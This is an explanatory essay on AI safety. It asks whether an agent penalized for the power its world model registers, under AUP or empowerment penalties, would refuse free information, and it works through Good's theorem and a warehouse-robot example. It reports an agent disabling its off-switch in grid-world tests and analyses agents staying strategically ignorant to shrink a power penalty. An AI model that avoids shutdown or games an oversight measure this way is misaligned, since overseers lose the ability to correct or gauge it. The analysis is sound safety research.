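# Would an AI agent penalized for power avoid learning what it can do?

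## What does it mean to penalize an agent for the power its own model registers?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to maximize a numerical score, called reward. A power penalty is a deduction from that score for the power the agent holds or gains, where power means how well the agent could achieve a wide range of goals from its current position. Some AI safety researchers propose such penalties as protection against badly written goals, since they reason that an agent with little power can do only limited harm with a bad goal. Applying the penalty requires measuring the agent's power, and in the main proposals this measurement is calculated from the agent's own world model, its internal account of what its actions would lead to. The agent might therefore keep the deduction small by staying weak, as the designers hope, or by not finding out what it can do.

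### Why designers would penalize power

The reward designers give an agent usually leaves out some of what they care about, and the agent has no reason to protect what is left out. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a robotic factory assistant. If a mistake in its reward sends it to the wrong place, the designers can fix the problem by correcting the reward, but if the mistake leads it to break expensive equipment, the correction comes too late to prevent the damage.

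Power makes the trouble worse because it helps with nearly any goal. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine, told to prove a mathematical conjecture called the Riemann hypothesis, that turns the whole planet into computers to improve its chances. The general claim, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue the same few means, including power, because those means serve a very wide range of goals.

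Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) stated this claim mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They measure the power of a position, roughly, as the best score an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose that each state of a small world carries a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck permanently in one state, such as being switched off, gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states will take the better one, and the larger of two random draws averages 2/3, so the extra option adds 1/6 on average. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can switch the agent off, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

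What this predicts about real systems is less clear. The theorem concerns agents that act optimally in worlds they can observe fully, though Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the analysis to other ways of making decisions, including learned and even random choice. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring that an agent will pursue power from the fact that power would help it. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he cares about other things as well. An agent that wants some power also does not necessarily want enough to disempower humanity, as arguments for catastrophe require. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence claim but shows that one often cannot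 rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The claim may therefore predict little, except about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

A designer could accept most of Thorstad's objection and still want the penalty, because an agent with a flawed goal will sometimes gain more power than its task requires. The objection does matter when weighing the penalty's drawbacks. If power-seeking is a modest risk, a penalty that creates problems of its own may not be worth using.

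### The AUP formula

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is a penalty that researchers have both analysed and tested. In the version of Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, an agent that takes action a in state s receives, in slightly simplified notation,

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · (1/n) · Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

- R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward.
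- The sum runs over n auxiliary goals, a set of other reward functions that the designer supplies. The agent never has to pursue them. They serve only as the yardstick for power.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total reward that the agent could still collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and from then on worked for nothing else. Future reward counts for somewhat less than immediate reward.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing, so Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the best the agent could still do on goal i after sitting out this one step. This comparison is the inaction baseline. (Turner calls it "stepwise", to set it apart from a comparison with a world in which the agent had never acted at all.)
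- λ is the penalty weight, the number that sets how heavily power counts against success at the task.

For example, an agent might have two auxiliary goals. After some action, the best values it could achieve for them are 0.9 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.6 if it had done nothing. The absolute differences are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. With λ at 1/2, the agent loses 0.15 from its task reward.

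Strictly speaking, AUP penalizes changes in power, including losses. The average of the absolute changes is never smaller than the absolute change in the average, so an action that changes the agent's power in the averaged sense always incurs a penalty of at least λ times the size of that change.

Losses are penalized because an agent that breaks a vase has set back every goal involving vases, quite possibly including the one its designers meant to give it. Turner also penalizes gains, to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers will switch the agent off unless it does something about it. Once off, it can achieve none of the auxiliary goals, so avoiding shutdown raises every Qᵢ compared with doing nothing. A penalty only for losses would not discourage this, and in Turner's tests in small grid worlds, the loss-only variant did disable its off-switch. A designer who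 dropped the penalty for gains to make learning easier would therefore also remove this safeguard.

The auxiliary goals need not include the goal the designers had in mind. Five randomly generated goals were enough in the grid worlds. A single one worked in SafeLife, a set of much larger grid games built on Conway's Game of Life, where Turner and colleagues scored side effects by how far the agent disturbed green patterns that its task reward ignored. On one of the easier tasks, with the penalty weight λ rising to 0.1, the agent earned 98% of the reward of an agent without the penalty and caused just over half the side effects. But with λ at 0.5 the reward fell from 30.9 to 12.1, and at 5 the agent stopped moving.

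### Empowerment

Empowerment, an older measure of power from information theory, is the information capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations. It is the most that someone who saw only the outcome could learn about which action the agent chose. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define it as the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of the mutual information between action and later observation. In a deterministic world, empowerment equals log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. A robot that can step up, down, left or right on an open grid can reach four outcomes, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If noise makes the results of two actions look alike, empowerment falls.

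The measure concerns what the agent could do. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this potential empowerment from effective empowerment, which is the influence the agent's actual behavior has on what happens. In the paper's example, a hiker on a summit with every trail open has high potential empowerment, and exercises it by walking down one of the trails. The kind of power penalty at issue here applies to standing on the summit.

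Most work on empowerment tries to increase it, because doing so makes agents avoid walls and pick up keys without being told to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed penalizing it instead. Under this penalty, a cleaning robot should prefer not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there. The paper also identified two problems with the idea. A button that cuts off electricity to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. And an agent under a simple empowerment penalty might smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

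In the vase example, the agent lowers its measured power by changing the world in a way that no designer wanted. Staying ignorant of what it can do would also keep its measured power low, and would be harder to notice because it requires no such change.

Empowerment and the averaged measure behind AUP can give different results. Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a new goal, provided that the possible goals are not biased in any particular direction. In continuous worlds, an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and almost no ability to adapt. This difference matters less to whether a penalized agent would avoid learning what it can do than something the two measures share.

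### Registered power and actual power

Both quantities come from a model. Salge and colleagues explain that to compute its empowerment, an agent needs a model of how its actions affect what it will later observe. In their grid example, a robot that knows its position has 2 bits of empowerment. If it does not know its position, it cannot predict what it will observe after any given step, so it calculates its empowerment as zero, even though its motors and the grid are unchanged. They add that an agent may dismiss a region as noisy only because it has not explored it, and that an agent seeking more empowerment in the long run would do better to explore. A penalty makes the agent seek less empowerment instead. In 2014 they wrote that the theory of learning and incomplete models in this setting had barely begun.

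AUP has the same dependence. The Qᵢ in the formula are meant to be the best achievable values, but Turner and colleagues write that in practice a learned estimate replaces each one. In the SafeLife experiments, the agent first took 100,000 random steps, and the researchers built the auxiliary goal from its observations. They then trained a network for a million steps to estimate how well the agent could do at that goal, and froze the network. Any errors left in the network carried into the penalty for the rest of training. In most of Turner's grid-world comparisons, by contrast, the agents planned with perfect models of their surroundings, so those tests were unlikely to show what happens when an agent can choose whether to learn.

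*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes the penalty's dependence on the agent's beliefs explicit. It describes an agent designed to accept shutdown and correction. One component is a version of AUP for agents that cannot see the whole state of the world. It uses the agent's probabilities over hidden states before and after an action, and penalizes the average shift in how well those states score on the auxiliary goals.

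So there are two things to keep apart. Registered power is the power that the agent's world model says it has. Actual power is what the agent could in fact bring about, whether or not its model shows it. Picture a robot in a locked room with the key lying on the floor, and suppose that its model represents the key as scrap metal. The room allows four distinguishable outcomes, and the corridor beyond the door would allow twelve more. The robot's registered power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and its actual power is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A penalty on empowerment would charge it for 2. (The gap can run the other way, if the model contains a door that somebody has since bricked up.)

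### A robot, two levers and a label

The published experiments do not isolate the choice between learning and not learning, so this section uses an invented case that does. A warehouse robot must deliver a crate. It can take a long route that it knows well, or it can pull one of two levers. One lever opens a door to a short route, and the other jams the door and makes the delivery fail. The robot's model assigns each lever a 50% chance of being the right one. A label beside the levers identifies the right one. The label is accurate, the robot knows this, and reading it takes no time or energy and does not reduce the robot's reward.

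| What happens | Task reward | Value for every auxiliary goal |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 0.8 | 0 |
| Right lever, through the door | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong lever | 0 | 0 |

The auxiliary goals all concern things on the far side of the door, so each is worth 1 if the robot gets through and 0 otherwise. Because the goals always have the same value, the averaging in the AUP formula makes no difference, and one number describes the robot's power. Any real set of goals would be less uniform.

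Reading the label raises the robot's registered power but not its actual power. One of the two levers opens the door whether or not the robot knows which, so its actual power is 1 throughout. Before reading, the robot's best plan for any auxiliary goal is to guess which lever to pull, so its registered power is 1/2, at least if the calculation assumes that it will learn nothing more before it acts. After reading, its registered power is 1.

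One could say that reading the label really does make the robot more powerful. Tarsney counts information among the ways of increasing an agent's power, and he describes an agent's situation by the gambles open to it. On that view, a certainty of getting through a door is plainly better than a 50% chance, so the penalty for reading the label would be working as intended. Whether to call this a gain in power or only a gain in knowledge of it will matter for judging how safe an ignorant robot is, but it doesn't affect the robot's score, which depends on the power its model registers either way.

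Without a power penalty, the robot would read the label, because reading it takes no effort and resolves the robot's only uncertainty. With the penalty, what it learns from the label still helps it deliver the crate but also raises its registered power. Might the robot then prefer not to read the label?

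## Why is free information normally worth having, and when is it not?

A robot without a power penalty has a simple reason to read the label: whatever it shows, the robot can still do what it would have done anyway, and it may discover a better option. The statistician I. J. Good formalized this argument as a theorem in 1967. If a penalized robot would rather not read the label, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail for it, so those assumptions are a good place to look for the reason.

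Others saw the point before Good did. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) mentions an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and draws attention to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson that later writers neglected. Good's version became the famous one, and its proof is short enough to go through in full.

### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose one act from a fixed list and can first make an observation with several possible findings. Let pₖ be the probability the agent assigns to finding k, and let V(a | k) be the score it expects from act a if k is the true finding.

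An agent that chooses without looking has to settle on a single act, whichever finding is true. It picks the act with the best average, so it expects

score without looking = maxₐ Σₖ pₖ · V(a | k)

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each finding, so it expects

score after looking = Σₖ pₖ · maxₐ V(a | k)

The average score of the best choices made after looking is at least as high as that of the best single choice made before. Let a\* be the act that the agent would choose without looking. For any finding, the best act scores at least as well as a\*, because a\* is still on the list. Since this holds for every finding, it also holds for the average over findings.

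The value of information is the score after looking minus the score without looking. It is zero if a\* would remain a best choice after every finding, and positive if the agent might find something that makes another act strictly better.

For the robot, the two findings are that the label marks the left-hand lever and that it marks the right-hand one.

| Act | Label marks left | Label marks right | Average |
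|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pull the left-hand lever | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pull the right-hand lever | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best act for each finding | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without reading the label, the robot takes the long route and scores 0.8. Reading it lets the robot pull the correct lever and score 1, so the label is worth 0.2.

A less reliable label would be worth less. If it were correct 90% of the time, the robot would follow it and expect 0.9, so reading it would be worth 0.1. At 70%, following it would bring only 0.7, so the robot would take the long route anyway and reading would be worth nothing. Reading the label still wouldn't do any harm, because a robot that knows how unreliable the label is can ignore it.

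The mathematician David Blackwell proved a more general result of this kind. Adding noise to a signal can never raise the expected score of someone who is deciding alone, and it is the only kind of change to a signal with this guarantee. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) takes this result as its starting point.

### The same result in terms of belief

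We can also see the theorem by plotting the robot's best expected score against its beliefs. Let b be the probability the robot assigns to the left-hand lever being correct. Pulling that lever has an expected score of b, pulling the other has 1 − b, and taking the long route has 0.8. The robot chooses the option with the highest expected score, so its best expected score is max(b, 1 − b, 0.8). The graph is flat at 0.8 in the middle and rises to 1 at both ends.

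A function with this shape is convex, meaning that a straight line joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A concave function bends the other way, like a dome, so such a line never passes above its graph.

The shape of the graph matters because looking spreads out an agent's beliefs without changing their average. Before the robot reads the label, b is 1/2. Afterwards b will be 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, so its average is still 1/2. The same is true of any evidence that an agent expects to handle correctly, because if it expected its probability to rise on average, it should already have raised it. Looking therefore replaces the graph's height at one point with an average of its heights at points on either side. If the graph is convex, that average is at least as high as the point in the middle, so the agent expects to lose nothing by looking. If the graph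 is concave, the average is at most as high, so the agent expects to gain nothing.

In an ordinary decision the graph is always convex, meaning it can only bend upwards, because each act's expected score is a straight line in b and the agent takes the highest line at each point. This is Good's theorem again. An agent can be averse to free information only if something else shapes its score.

### What the proof relies on

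Each part of the proof carries an assumption:

- Looking costs nothing. Neither formula subtracts anything for it.
- Looking does not change the facts or how likely they are, so the same pₖ appear in both formulas.
- Looking does not change what the outcomes are worth, so V(a | k) is also the same in both.
- The agent that chooses after looking has the same aims as the agent deciding whether to look, and reasons correctly from what it found.

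The assumption that the information is free is the least interesting of these. If reading the label used up time worth 0.3 to the robot, the robot should leave it unread, because the information is worth only 0.2. The other assumptions can fail even when looking takes no time, money or effort.

Even perfect information can be not worth having if observing makes a good outcome less likely. Suppose a bet pays 1 if it wins and nothing otherwise, and the alternative is a sure 0.3. The bet has a 0.75 probability of winning if the agent doesn't look, but looking lowers this to 0.60. Without looking, the agent takes the bet and expects 0.75. If it looks, it learns for certain whether the bet would win. It then bets in the 60% of cases where it would win and takes 0.3 in the rest, which averages only 0.72.

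Other people can also change the facts in response to what someone knows. Bertschinger and colleagues use a standard example from economics, in which two manufacturers of the same good decide how much to produce. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. If both decide at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose one of them, the follower, sees how much the other has produced before she decides. The leader knows she will see it, so he produces 6. Her best reply is 3, and the price falls to 3. He earns 18, and she earns 9 instead of the 16 she earned without the information.

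She can't avoid the loss by ignoring what she saw. If she produced 4 as before, the price would fall to 2 and she would earn only 8. She loses because the leader knows she will look. If she could look without his knowing, he would have no reason to produce more, and she would lose nothing.

Free information can also leave you worse off when nobody responds to your learning it. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has prepared two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds $1 million if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds an offer to look inside the opaque box before choosing, and supposes that the predictor took your response to this offer into account. If you looked, you would take both boxes, because that would get you $1,000 more whatever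 you saw. The predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

Looking is strong evidence that the box is empty, although it doesn't cause the box to be empty, since the predictor had already filled it or left it empty. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what one should expect on learning that one has done it, so someone who follows it will refuse to look. She expects about $1 million if she takes the opaque box without looking and about $1,000 if she looks.

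Causal decision theory considers only what an act causes. It recommends taking both boxes whether or not you look, so someone who follows it loses nothing by looking. But Schwarz also has a case against this theory. A psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about either, and puts $1 in it. Someone who saw where the dollar went gives you a note that is 90% likely to name the correct box. You will get the dollar if you leave the note unread, because you will take the box the psychologist predicted, but if you read it, you will follow it and get only 90 cents on average.

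### A later self with other aims

An agent that gathers information first leaves the decision to its later self, and the proof assumes that the later self can be trusted to make it. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study people for whom this assumption fails. In their model, a person decides whether to consume something that affects his future welfare, and he can learn how large the effect is through free sampling. His priorities change over time, so what he will want tomorrow differs from what he now wants his future self to do.

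A simple example shows why someone might stop gathering information. A smoker expects 3 units of pleasure from smoking tomorrow, followed by a harm of either 4 or 10 units, with equal probability. Today he gives both the pleasure and the harm their full weight, so he wants to abstain in either case. But he knows that tomorrow he will give the harm only half its weight.

If he stays uncertain, he will count the average harm of 7 as 3.5 tomorrow, which is more than the pleasure, so he will abstain. If he learns that the harm is 10, he will count it as 5 and also abstain. But if he learns that it is 4, he will count it as 2 and smoke, at a net loss of 1 by today's standards. Finding out therefore has an expected value of −0.5. Carrillo and Mariotti use the term strategic ignorance for avoiding information because having it would leave one worse off by one's own standards. In their model, each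 of the person's successive selves does at least as well if he stops learning early as if he learns everything.

The later self might instead have the same aims but reason badly. The usual rule for learning, conditionalization, is to adopt the probabilities one had already assigned on the supposition of that evidence. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent unsure whether it will follow this rule can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. For example, a robot that conditionalizes on the label that is correct 70% of the time takes the long route and loses nothing by reading it. A robot that trusted the label completely would pull the marked lever, for an expected value of 0.7 instead of 0.8. Any chance that the robot will do this makes reading the label a net loss, because reading it has no offsetting benefit.

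Finally, the proof works only if the agent has exact probabilities. In 2008, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined when an agent would pay to avoid free information. This can happen when the agent has only a range of probabilities for some event.

A fair coin has landed out of sight, and a hidden card is red or blue with a probability you can't estimate at all. You can take 40 cents or a bet that pays $1 if the coin shows heads, and you judge each option by its lowest expected payoff across the probabilities you consider possible. The chance of heads is 1/2, so you value the bet at 50 cents and take it. A friend then offers to tell you whether the coin and card match, where heads matches red and tails matches blue. If she says they match, the coin shows heads only if the card is red, and for all you know the probability of red is zero, so you switch to the 40 cents.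 If she says they don't match, the coin shows heads only if the card is blue, and you switch for the same reason. Since you would end up with 40 cents either way, you would pay up to 10 cents now to stop her from telling you.

### The crime novel

None of these cases resembles the warehouse. The same lever opens the door whether or not the robot reads the label, and nobody predicts the robot's choice or reacts to it. The robot has exact probabilities, and we don't need to suppose that its aims change or that it reasons badly. The remaining assumption is that looking doesn't change what the outcomes are worth.

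Schwarz illustrates this with a choice between a crime novel and a biography, an example he adapts from Bradley and Steele. The reader prefers the novel because she enjoys suspense, but before choosing, she can look up who the villain is. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her if she doesn't know the ending and 3 if she does, and the biography is worth 6. Without looking, she reads the novel and gets 10. If she looks, she switches to the biography and gets 6, so the free information is worth −4 to her.

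The idea behind Good's proof is that one can always act as if one had not looked. That fails here because, although she can still read the novel after reading the plot summary, it is no longer worth 10. The loss comes from her knowing who the villain is, since the novel would have been just as good with the butler as the murderer, provided she didn't know it. Schwarz's repaired proof requires, among other conditions, roughly that if a fact is true, an act is as likely to lead to any given amount of value whether or not you know the fact when you choose the act. The novel breaks this condition.

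He also explains why the problem is easy to miss in the proof. The proof assumes that the possible findings are facts such as "the butler did it" and "the gardener did it", one of which is true whether or not the reader looks. But someone who reads the summary also learns that she now knows the ending. The findings should include this, but then each of them implies that the novel is spoiled, and none of them is true if she doesn't look. Schwarz argues that the same thing happens in every realistic case of learning. It usually does no harm, because the value of most acts doesn't depend on what the person knows.

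A commenter on his page suggests that reading the novel in suspense and reading it with the ending known are different acts. We can describe the case that way. Each act then keeps a fixed value, and reading the summary removes the better act from the list of options. The case is then not a counterexample to the theorem, which compares choices from the same list, but the novel's reader is still better off not reading the summary.

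### Scores that depend on belief

Economists have built a general theory of cases like the novel by assuming that a person's beliefs directly affect how well off they are. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews this work. In a model that Andrew Caplin and John Leahy published in 2001, people care about what eventually happens to them and also about how they feel now, including how they feel about what may happen. A patient might then refuse a free medical test because a bad result would mean months of dread.

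We can predict when this will happen from the convex and concave graphs. Suppose a patient's peace of mind equals the square root of the probability she gives to being healthy, which is a concave function. At a probability of 1/2, her peace of mind is about 0.71. An accurate test will move the probability to 1 or 0, with equal chance, so her peace of mind after the test will be 0.5 on average. If the result can't affect what she does, the test leaves her worse off by about 0.21 on average. This is because bad news would lower her peace of mind by more than good news would raise it, and she can't expect the news to be good on average.

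The calculation changes if the illness can be treated. If finding it early is worth 0.5 to a patient who has it, the test has an expected benefit of 0.25, which slightly outweighs the 0.21. If finding it early is worth only 0.3, the expected benefit is 0.15, and she is better off without the test. The usefulness of information and the direct effect of belief are separate terms, and either can be larger.

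Grant, Kajii and Polak (1998), in *Intrinsic Preference for Information*, extend the rule to a much wider class of preferences, including those of people who do not maximize expected utility. They show that people with smooth preferences like information for its own sake exactly when those preferences satisfy a form of convexity. In the simple case above, the corresponding rule is that an agent whose score is concave in its beliefs is averse to information unless the information is useful enough to compensate.

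Golman and colleagues point out that, as an account of human behavior, the concave score implies far more avoidance of information than researchers observe, and that people sometimes pay for information they cannot use. This objection has little force for an artificial agent whose score comes from a formula, because we can work out mathematically whether the formula rewards or punishes certainty without studying human psychology.

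A penalty on registered power makes the robot's score depend on its beliefs. Its situation is closer to the crime novel than to the medical test, because the test might bring good news, while a summary spoils the novel whoever the villain is. Reading the label changes only what the robot knows about the levers, but that raises its registered power from 1/2 to 1, as calculated earlier, whichever lever the label marks. The deduction therefore grows either way.

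Reading the label is itself free, and the penalty applies to what the robot learns from it. A penalty for reading would be the same whatever the robot learned, but a blank label would leave the robot's registered power unchanged, just as a plot summary too garbled to follow would not spoil the novel. The penalty for learning has to be weighed against the 0.2 that the same knowledge is worth for the delivery.

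## How does a power penalty make information costly?

Reading the label adds 0.2 to the robot's delivery score and 0.5 to its registered power. If the penalty weight is λ, reading changes the robot's total score by 0.2 − 0.5λ, which is positive only if λ is below 0.4. With a penalty weight of 0.5, for example, the robot would leave the label unread, even though reading carries no other penalty and the label is certain to be right.

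The table below gives the scores for λ = 0.6, assuming that the robot could return to the levers after taking the long route and so would give up no power by taking it. The gain in power is relative to doing nothing, as in AUP.

| What the robot does | Task reward | Gain in registered power | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the label unread, takes the long route | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
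| Reads the label, pulls the right lever | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Reads the label, takes the long route anyway | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The last row shows where Good's proof fails. The robot can still take the long route after reading, as it would have without reading, but it then scores 0.5 instead of 0.8.

The threshold of 0.4 assumes that taking the long route doesn't mean giving up the levers for good. If it did, AUP would also deduct 0.5λ for that loss of power. The robot could then avoid all penalties only by guessing a lever, which earns 0.5 on average, so it would read the label for any λ below 1.

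### The rule for any decision

The same calculation works for any agent and any free information. Let b be the agent's belief, the probabilities it assigns to the possible facts, and let V(b) be the best expected task reward it can get with that belief. Let P(b) be its registered power, which is the best expected value it could achieve for each auxiliary goal, averaged over those goals. This is fixed-belief power because it assumes the agent will learn nothing more before it acts.

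Looking replaces b with a new belief b′. The agent doesn't know in advance what b′ will be, but it knows how likely each possibility is, so it can take averages, written E:

value of the information for the task = E[V(b′)] − V(b)

value of the information for power = E[P(b′)] − P(b)

Neither of these can be negative. For the task, this is Good's theorem. The theorem also covers power, which is the average value of several ordinary decisions, one for each auxiliary goal. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) extends the convexity argument from two levers to any number of possible facts. Its results imply that a more informative signal raises registered power by at least as much as a less informative one.

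With the penalty, looking changes the agent's expected score by

value for the task − λ × value for power

The agent therefore refuses free information whenever λ is greater than the information's value for the task divided by its value for power. If the penalty also applies when a finding lowers the agent's power, as it can under AUP, the average penalty for looking is at least as large, because bad news about the agent's options adds to the penalty instead of offsetting it.

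In effect, the agent is penalized according to how much it learns. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, uses a formula of the same form for the cost of acquiring information, with a general function of belief in place of λP. His function is strictly convex, so any learning has a cost. With registered power, some learning can go unpenalized. If the robot is already 90% sure that the left-hand lever is correct, a clue that moves it to 85% or 95% would not change its best plan for any auxiliary goal, and so would add no penalty.

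### Which information the agent refuses

Some information helps only with the task. Suppose the warehouse holds two crates that look alike, and a number on the side shows which one to deliver. Checking the number doesn't help the robot achieve goals on the far side of the door, so the robot will check it however large λ is.

In the opposite case, the notice gives the code to a storeroom that the robot doesn't need to enter. Suppose one auxiliary goal in ten depends on getting into the storeroom, and the robot has almost no chance of guessing the code. Reading the notice then raises its registered power by about 0.1 but doesn't help with the delivery. The robot loses 0.06 by reading it at λ = 0.6, and 0.001 at λ = 0.01. It prefers not to read the notice at any positive λ, because reading has no benefit to offset the penalty.

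Much of what an agent could learn about its surroundings is like the storeroom code, irrelevant to the current job but useful for another. At a low penalty weight, though, the agent loses so little by learning such things that almost any convenience would outweigh the loss. The robot would probably read the notice if it had to go even slightly out of its way to avoid seeing it.

Unreliable information does worse than one might expect. Here are the figures for labels that are correct less than 100% of the time, starting from a robot with no idea which lever is right:

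| How often the label is correct | Value for the delivery | Value for power | The robot refuses to read if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A label that is correct 70% of the time doesn't help with the delivery, but it still improves the robot's guess about the levers, which helps with every auxiliary goal. At λ = 0.3, the robot would read a perfect label but not one that is 90% reliable. An agent that learns from many small clues may therefore refuse the first one if it judges each clue separately, even though the whole series would have been worth having.

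The robot's starting belief also matters, and in this example the penalty discourages learning more when the robot is less sure which lever is right. If it is already 70% sure of the left-hand lever, a perfect label is still worth 0.2 to the delivery, because the robot would otherwise take the long route. But reading the label raises registered power only from 0.7 to 1, so the threshold for λ rises from 0.4 to about 0.67. At λ = 0.6, a robot with no idea about the levers would refuse to read the label, but if it overheard a remark that made it 70% sure, it would read it.

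### Why unbiased beliefs don't remove the cost

One might object that a rational agent never expects evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction, so it shouldn't expect its estimate of its own power to go up.

The premise that b, the probability the robot gives to the left-hand lever, stays at 1/2 on average is correct. But registered power is the probability that the robot's best guess is right, which is the larger of b and 1 − b. This is 1/2 before the robot reads the label and 1 afterwards, whichever lever the label marks. The robot can therefore predict that reading will make it sure of one lever, even though it can't predict which.

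Jensen's inequality, a rule about averages of convex functions, is the general principle behind Good's theorem. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (De Lara, 2025) uses it to prove that information never has negative value in an ordinary decision. The inequality applies equally to fixed-belief power.

The objection does hold for any quantity that is linear in the agent's beliefs. For example, the expected result of always pulling the left-hand lever is 0.5 before the robot reads the label and 0.5 on average afterwards. A penalty based on what one fixed plan would achieve for each auxiliary goal would therefore not discourage learning, at least on average. But such a penalty would hardly measure power, which depends on what the agent could achieve if it chose its plan to suit the goal. The objection also has force if the measure of power already counts what the agent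 could learn by looking, because an unread label then adds to the agent's power.

### Information as a form of power

A designer might reply that the penalty is working as intended, since Tarsney counts information as a form of power. He compares positions by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. In the simplest sense of power he defines, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more.

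Tarsney argues that free information can never shrink this set, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. He notes that this argument is close to Good's theorem and grants that it is somewhat idealized, since information is almost never literally free.

The warehouse fits this description well. The three possible outcomes are that the robot takes the long route, the door opens, or the door jams. Before reading the label, the robot can take the long route, accept an even chance of the door opening or jamming, or randomize between the two, so it can't make opening more likely than jamming. After reading, it can bring about any of the three outcomes with certainty, including jamming the door on purpose. It can also randomize to get any mixture of them, which is the most that any position with these outcomes can offer.

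A robot that liked the long route best would gain nothing from the label, because it could already choose that route. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely, but not certain, to pick the position with the larger set of lotteries. The choice is nearly certain only if the new position improves on the old one in every direction, as more money or energy might. The label does not do this, because it offers no improvement to a robot that is already guaranteed the route it wants.

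Reading the label is a gain in power on Tarsney's definition, so a power penalty should apply to it. A designer who doesn't want a warehouse robot to be able to go everywhere has a reason to keep door codes from it, and a penalty that makes the robot avoid door codes helps her do that. She also, in a sense, chose the loss on the delivery. By setting λ to 0.6, she accepted losing up to 0.3 of reward to avoid a gain of 0.5 in power, and here the robot loses only 0.2.

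If she is still unhappy that the robot takes the long route when it could have read a label, she may have set λ too high, in which case she can lower it. Or she may care less about power that comes from knowing things than about power that comes from, say, collecting keys. Lowering λ won't help with that, because the formula uses λ to weight both kinds of power, so the penalty on keys would weaken by the same proportion.

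How a power term affects the value of information depends on its sign. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes rewarding power instead of penalizing it, and describes an AI system that tries to increase the power of the people around it. The paper offers the intuition, but no proof, that such a system would give people useful information, reduce their uncertainty and teach them skills. We should expect this if information raises people's measured power as it does the robot's.

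### When would the agent welcome all information?

The ratio rule deals with one piece of information at a time. We can also ask whether there are tasks for which the agent would never refuse any free information, whatever its prior beliefs.

Economists have recently studied a question with the same structure, which is when every piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision as in another. Whitmeyer shows that this is true exactly when the difference between the two best expected scores is a convex function of belief. Several people had noted versions of this result before. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) also proves that the decision in which information is worth more must be equivalent to the other decision plus an independent one, with the two payoffs added.

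De Lara's earlier paper illustrates this with a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. A diner who chooses both a starter and a dessert will always value information about the restaurant at least as much as one who chooses only a starter. A diner who chooses one dish, either a starter or a dessert, may value it less than the one who chooses only a starter. For example, if she is sure to prefer the desserts, she has no use for information about the starters.

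Neither economist discusses power penalties, but we can treat registered power as the score in an imaginary decision. In this decision, the agent writes down a plan for each auxiliary goal, and its payoff is λ times the average of what the plans would achieve. A penalized agent welcomes all free information if and only if that information is always worth at least as much for the task as for the imaginary decision. De Lara's theorem implies that this condition holds only if the task is equivalent to the whole imaginary decision plus something independent of it.

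For the robot, the imaginary decision is to name a lever and receive λ if it is the right one. If there were no long route, the delivery would contain this decision for any λ up to 1. The robot would have to pull a lever and would get 1 for the right one, which is the same as getting λ for naming the right lever and 1 − λ for naming it again. At those weights, it would therefore welcome all information about the levers. The same holds whenever the task is the only auxiliary goal, because the penalized score is then (1 − λ) times the task score. The agent welcomes all information if λ is at most 1 and refuses any useful information if λ is higher.

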